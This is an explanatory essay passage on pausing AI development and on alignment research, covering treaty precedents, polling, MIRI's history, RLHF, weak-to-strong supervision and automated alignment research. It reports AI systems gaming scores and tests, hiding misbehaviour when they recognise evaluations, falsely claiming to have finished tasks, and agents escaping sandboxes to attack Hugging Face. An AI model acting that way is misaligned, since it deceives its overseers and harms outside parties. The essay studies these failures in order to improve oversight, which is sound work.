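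The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people under the cover of a civilian drug-research organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The truth came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A treaty on superintelligence without inspections could fail in the same way, since the work would also look like ordinary industry and an accident would have an innocent explanation. The main reason to hope that cheating would be easier to detect is that a hidden AI project would need more power and more specialised equipment than a germ laboratory.

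The pause on recombinant DNA research worked without a treaty. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the dangers proved smaller than Berg's group had feared.

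This is the closest precedent for pacing, because the scientists stopped briefly, wrote rules and then resumed their work. It was also an easy case, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody had yet built an industry on the method. A laboratory did not risk losing a trillion-dollar market or a war by waiting seven months, though it might lose a discovery to a rival.

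### Public support

Most Americans polled on the question want AI development to slow down, but the size of the majority depends on what the pollster asks. In 2023, just after an open letter called for a six-month pause, YouGov tried several wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause and 19% to 23% against. A few weeks later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). Later that year, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up, and 72% chose slower and 8% faster.

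The three results measure different things. Someone can favor a slower pace in general and still oppose a complete six-month halt. Naming the experts who signed a letter can win support from people who trust experts, and a middle option attracts people who haven't thought about the issue. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 figure of 64% includes the condition that developers wait until superintelligence is proven safe, and few people will say they want it before then.

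People can tell a pollster they favour a pause without giving anything up, and they may still choose candidates for their views on prices or immigration. The 2023 polls were also taken three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies said that they themselves were going too fast.

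## Whether alignment research can be ready in time

A slowdown makes superintelligence safer only if researchers can use the extra time to learn how to align it. MIRI turned to that problem around 2003, so two decades of work give some idea of how fast alignment research progresses.

### What the 2014 agenda produced

The best-known result of the theoretical work that Soares and Fallenstein called for in 2014 came two years later, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI worked out how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π might give each of the ten digits a 10% chance, although logic already fixes the answer. Ordinary probability theory can't justify this, because it assumes the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant's method, logical induction,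 treats each probability as the price of a bet. It adjusts the prices so that no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited loss. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly to be useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares also published a decision theory under which exact copies of an agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Abram Demski and Garrabrant described the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

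Companies train today's language models to predict text and then to score well on tasks and ratings, and neither stage uses logical induction or a new decision theory. The theorists had more influence on which problems researchers look for in models. In 2019 Garrabrant wrote a paper with Evan Hubinger and others explaining how a trained system might acquire a goal of its own and behave well only until training ended. Researchers now test models for signs of this.

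MIRI changed course twice. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), describes a move in 2017 to research that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. That judgment did not cover the 2014 agenda, whose team continued until June 2024. Nobody had shown the theory to be wrong, but MIRI then announced that the team would leave because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results before superintelligence arrived.

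By then MIRI had made public communication and policy its main work, with the aim of stopping frontier development for "a very long time", according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was nine years until general AI. Bourgon wrote that hope of a technical solution had fallen, while the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI continued only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*.

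Soares and Yudkowsky go further than most supporters of a halt. They think people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment. That could take decades, so the halt would have to last that long. One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's statement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength and could support regulation. A reader of the statement predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing research.

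An employee who commented on the fundraiser in a personal capacity still thought the theoretical team had been "a slam dunk at the time", but said the later engineering push had produced essentially nothing. Ord had guessed in 2014 that early research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth of later research. The record fits his guess fairly well if we count only usable methods, but less well if we also count ideas and trained people, as he did. MIRI's pessimism deserves some weight because MIRI had good reason to want the work to succeed. But MIRI wanted a theory that explained why a system could be trusted, and its failure to find one in time doesn't show that less ambitious methods will fail.

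### Early research that companies adopted

One piece of early alignment research did reach ordinary products. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. They showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to give each clip a score *r* so that

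chance that the person prefers clip A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%, and if it scores three points more, 95%. The robot then practised to raise its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

This was the start of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later used to make language models polite and helpful. The method was first used on simulated robots, and it also worked for chatbots because it works on anything that can be trained with a score. It also made products better, so companies had a reason to pay for it.

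The same experiments showed the method's weakness. Christiano and his colleagues trained another simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the person watching to be holding the object. A second camera would have revealed the trick. People supervising a superintelligence would have to judge work such as a million lines of code or a proof in unfamiliar mathematics, and they might have no way to see the mistakes. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

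### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a substitute, in which a weak model supervised a strong one. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with many mistakes, and they trained GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

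(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, its student 75%, and a student trained on correct answers 90%, the teacher's student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

GPT-4 did better than its teacher. On ordinary language tasks, when the teacher was smallest relative to the student, plain training recovered about a quarter of the gap between the teacher's performance and GPT-4's full ability. Burns and his colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. Plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the task closest to real alignment training, which was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

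A small model teaching GPT-4 is an imperfect analogy for people teaching a superintelligence. GPT-4 had already learned things its teacher didn't know from human writing, whereas a superintelligence might know things that no person has written down. A superintelligence would also have read a great deal about how people think, so it might copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied the small model's.

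The experiment came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out in 2023 to solve the core of the problem in four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

In 2025 another group, led by Jiaxin Wen, trained a model without a teacher. Their method searches for a set of labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On several tasks this worked about as well as training on correct answers. But it failed when the researchers wanted something arbitrary, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun. The method can draw out a distinction the model already makes but can't be used to specify what people want.

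Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the original problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results in a forum. They recovered 97% of the gap in five days, for about $18,000.

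That result is less general than it looks. The student was a small model with four billion parameters. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly.

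The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. On the programming task, they grouped solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Limiting how often the agents could submit answers didn't stop this unless the limit was extremely tight. The researchers could catch these shortcuts because they had the correct answers, which someone supervising a superintelligence wouldn't have.

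### Automated repairs to known failures

The strongest recent evidence of progress concerns faults that people can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten of these faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, invented training methods and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour.

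Every fault had three to five tests. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvement on each, where 1 meant a perfect result and 0 meant no change. Improvements of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 average 0.6 but have a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to help on every test to score above 0. The agents never saw the test questions. A method failed automatically if it clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Another test stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

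For each of the ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden test for that fault. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal improved the score without harming the model's other abilities. The comparison favored the agents, because each human had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents'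 figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 a researcher could earn for one eight-hour proposal.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples. If such methods keep working, the alignment tax for known faults could be very small, and even a developer in a hurry might accept it.

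Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They didn't check whether the repairs survive long training on other tasks, which is how developers now add much of a model's ability. An agent can't repair a fault that nobody has written a test for. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and because each test would take that long, the agents could try far fewer ideas.

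The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and none of these were among the methods they reported. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others either built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden step. The researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that try harder.

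### Better behaviour, weaker evidence

Developers check whether a model is safe mainly by testing its behaviour and monitoring its written chain of thought. Both methods became less reliable in 2026.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models. Marcus also thought Astra was easier to align, so a model may be behaving better while its developers know less about why. Astra could also tell about half the time that it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, its developers will see misbehaviour in 5% of tests. If it recognises 95%, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5% and may conclude that the model is twenty times safer than it is.

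A training method that teaches a model to recognise tests can also look as if it has fixed the model's behaviour. For this reason, Chen and colleagues, working on Opus 4.8, rejected any method that increased the model's awareness of being tested. They also suggest that automated researchers could work on making models easier to monitor. That might help, but if agents optimise a measure of how readable a model's reasoning is, the reasoning may become easier to read without becoming more honest.

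In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. The agents showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. Like the agents in the weak-to-strong study, but on a larger scale, they were looking for a high score by a route nobody intended. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes, which explains how the agents got out but not why training had left them willing to attack a real company.

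*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company reports that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. A superintelligence would be working on the hardest tasks, where its overseers would be least able to notice cheating or false claims.

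### Handing alignment research to AI

If superintelligence is only a few years away, human researchers probably can't finish alignment research alone, so many people at the frontier companies hope that AI will do most of it. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, describe the usual plan, in which developers begin with a system they have good reason to trust. It helps them align a slightly more capable successor and judge whether that successor is safe. The successor then does the same for the next system.

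The plan needs a trustworthy first system and small steps between generations. Above all, people must judge correctly at every step, because one mistake would put an untrustworthy system in charge of the remaining steps. The table shows the chance that every judgment is right, assuming errors are independent.

| Chance that each judgment is right | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
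| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Soares and Fallenstein thought people could not safely delegate this work to systems that might deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Some research tasks have clear answers, such as writing a program that must pass a test. Others don't, such as deciding whether the results of an honesty test are evidence about a much more capable model, and people can get these wrong without finding out.

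Training makes this worse. Suppose a system's research contains 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers can recognise 90. Training the system to satisfy reviewers removes those 90 and leaves the 10 that nobody notices. The research then looks almost perfect, so people trust it more. The system may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent gives a test for hidden goals a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

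Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. If five tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 (0.2⁵). But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all five fail, they all miss it about once in 20. AI systems that do research and share the same training are likely to share assumptions, and they may produce so many studies that nobody can trace which ones depend on each other.

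Scientists usually correct errors by trying things and seeing what fails. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether until experiments showed otherwise. That mistake only delayed their work, whereas people who wrongly trusted a superintelligence might not get a chance to correct theirs.

Supporters of delegation can accept much of this and still hand over the parts that people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is particularly hopeful about automating experiments, including experiments on ways to supervise AI and detect deception. If these succeed, people can check more of the research and so delegate more of it. A developer might also get useful research from a system it doesn't trust by having a weaker, trusted system examine all the output. So the early claim was too strong as a rule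 about all alignment research, but it still applies to the final judgment that a more capable system is safe, where a deceptive system would have the most to gain.

Alignment research may not be ready in time if AI speeds it up less than capability research. Suppose AI can instantly do 90% of the work of making models more capable but only 60% of the work of aligning them, and people do the rest at their old speed. Capability research then goes ten times as fast, and alignment research 2.5 times. An alignment problem that would have taken ten years takes four, but in those four years capability research makes 40 years of progress at the old rate. These figures are invented, but Chen and colleagues worry about a similar gap because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which exempts safety work, is one way to reduce the gap.

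### Whether alignment work makes things worse

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment research does more harm than good. He grants that a superintelligence might escape control, but he thinks the deeper danger is the power it would give to anyone, or anything, that used it. If cheap technologies capable of killing most of humanity are possible, superintelligence would help people find them sooner, whether or not it stayed under human control.

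Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and ChatGPT's success brought enormous sums into the AI race. Since companies will pay for whatever makes their products acceptable, Nielsen expects this kind of safety to be well supplied. He would rather people worked on what the market undersupplies, such as better institutions, defences against dangerous technology, or a slowdown.

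Nielsen has a point about the history, but it's hard to know how much difference the method made. Christiano, who began the work, reviewed it in 2023 and thought it had done more good than harm. Companies wanted helpful chatbots and might soon have found another way to make them. Nielsen's argument is weaker against research that doesn't improve products. The theory MIRI sponsored did little to speed up ChatGPT and, for the same reason, little to align it. The Superalignment team's trouble getting computing power suggests that the market supplies much less research on controlling future systems than on improving present ones.

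Another reply is that an aligned superintelligence could refuse to develop technologies that society can't handle, and could help build defences against them. An unaligned one might do neither, and might not even need a new weapon to do harm if people had already put AI in charge of their factories and power grids. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen answered that alignment is still only one part of making superintelligence safe, and that alignment work has so far probably brought superintelligence closer.

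His argument about misuse is harder to answer when there are many developers, because knowing how to align a model doesn't stop someone else from undoing the work. An army may want a system without the limits a company puts on its chatbot. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

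The same is true of loss of control, because a careful developer's alignment method doesn't protect anyone from a rival that skips it. If two governments both used the method, their obedient systems could still work against each other. The careful developer's system might be able to stop the others, but only by having the kind of power over other countries that makes their governments afraid of losing the race.
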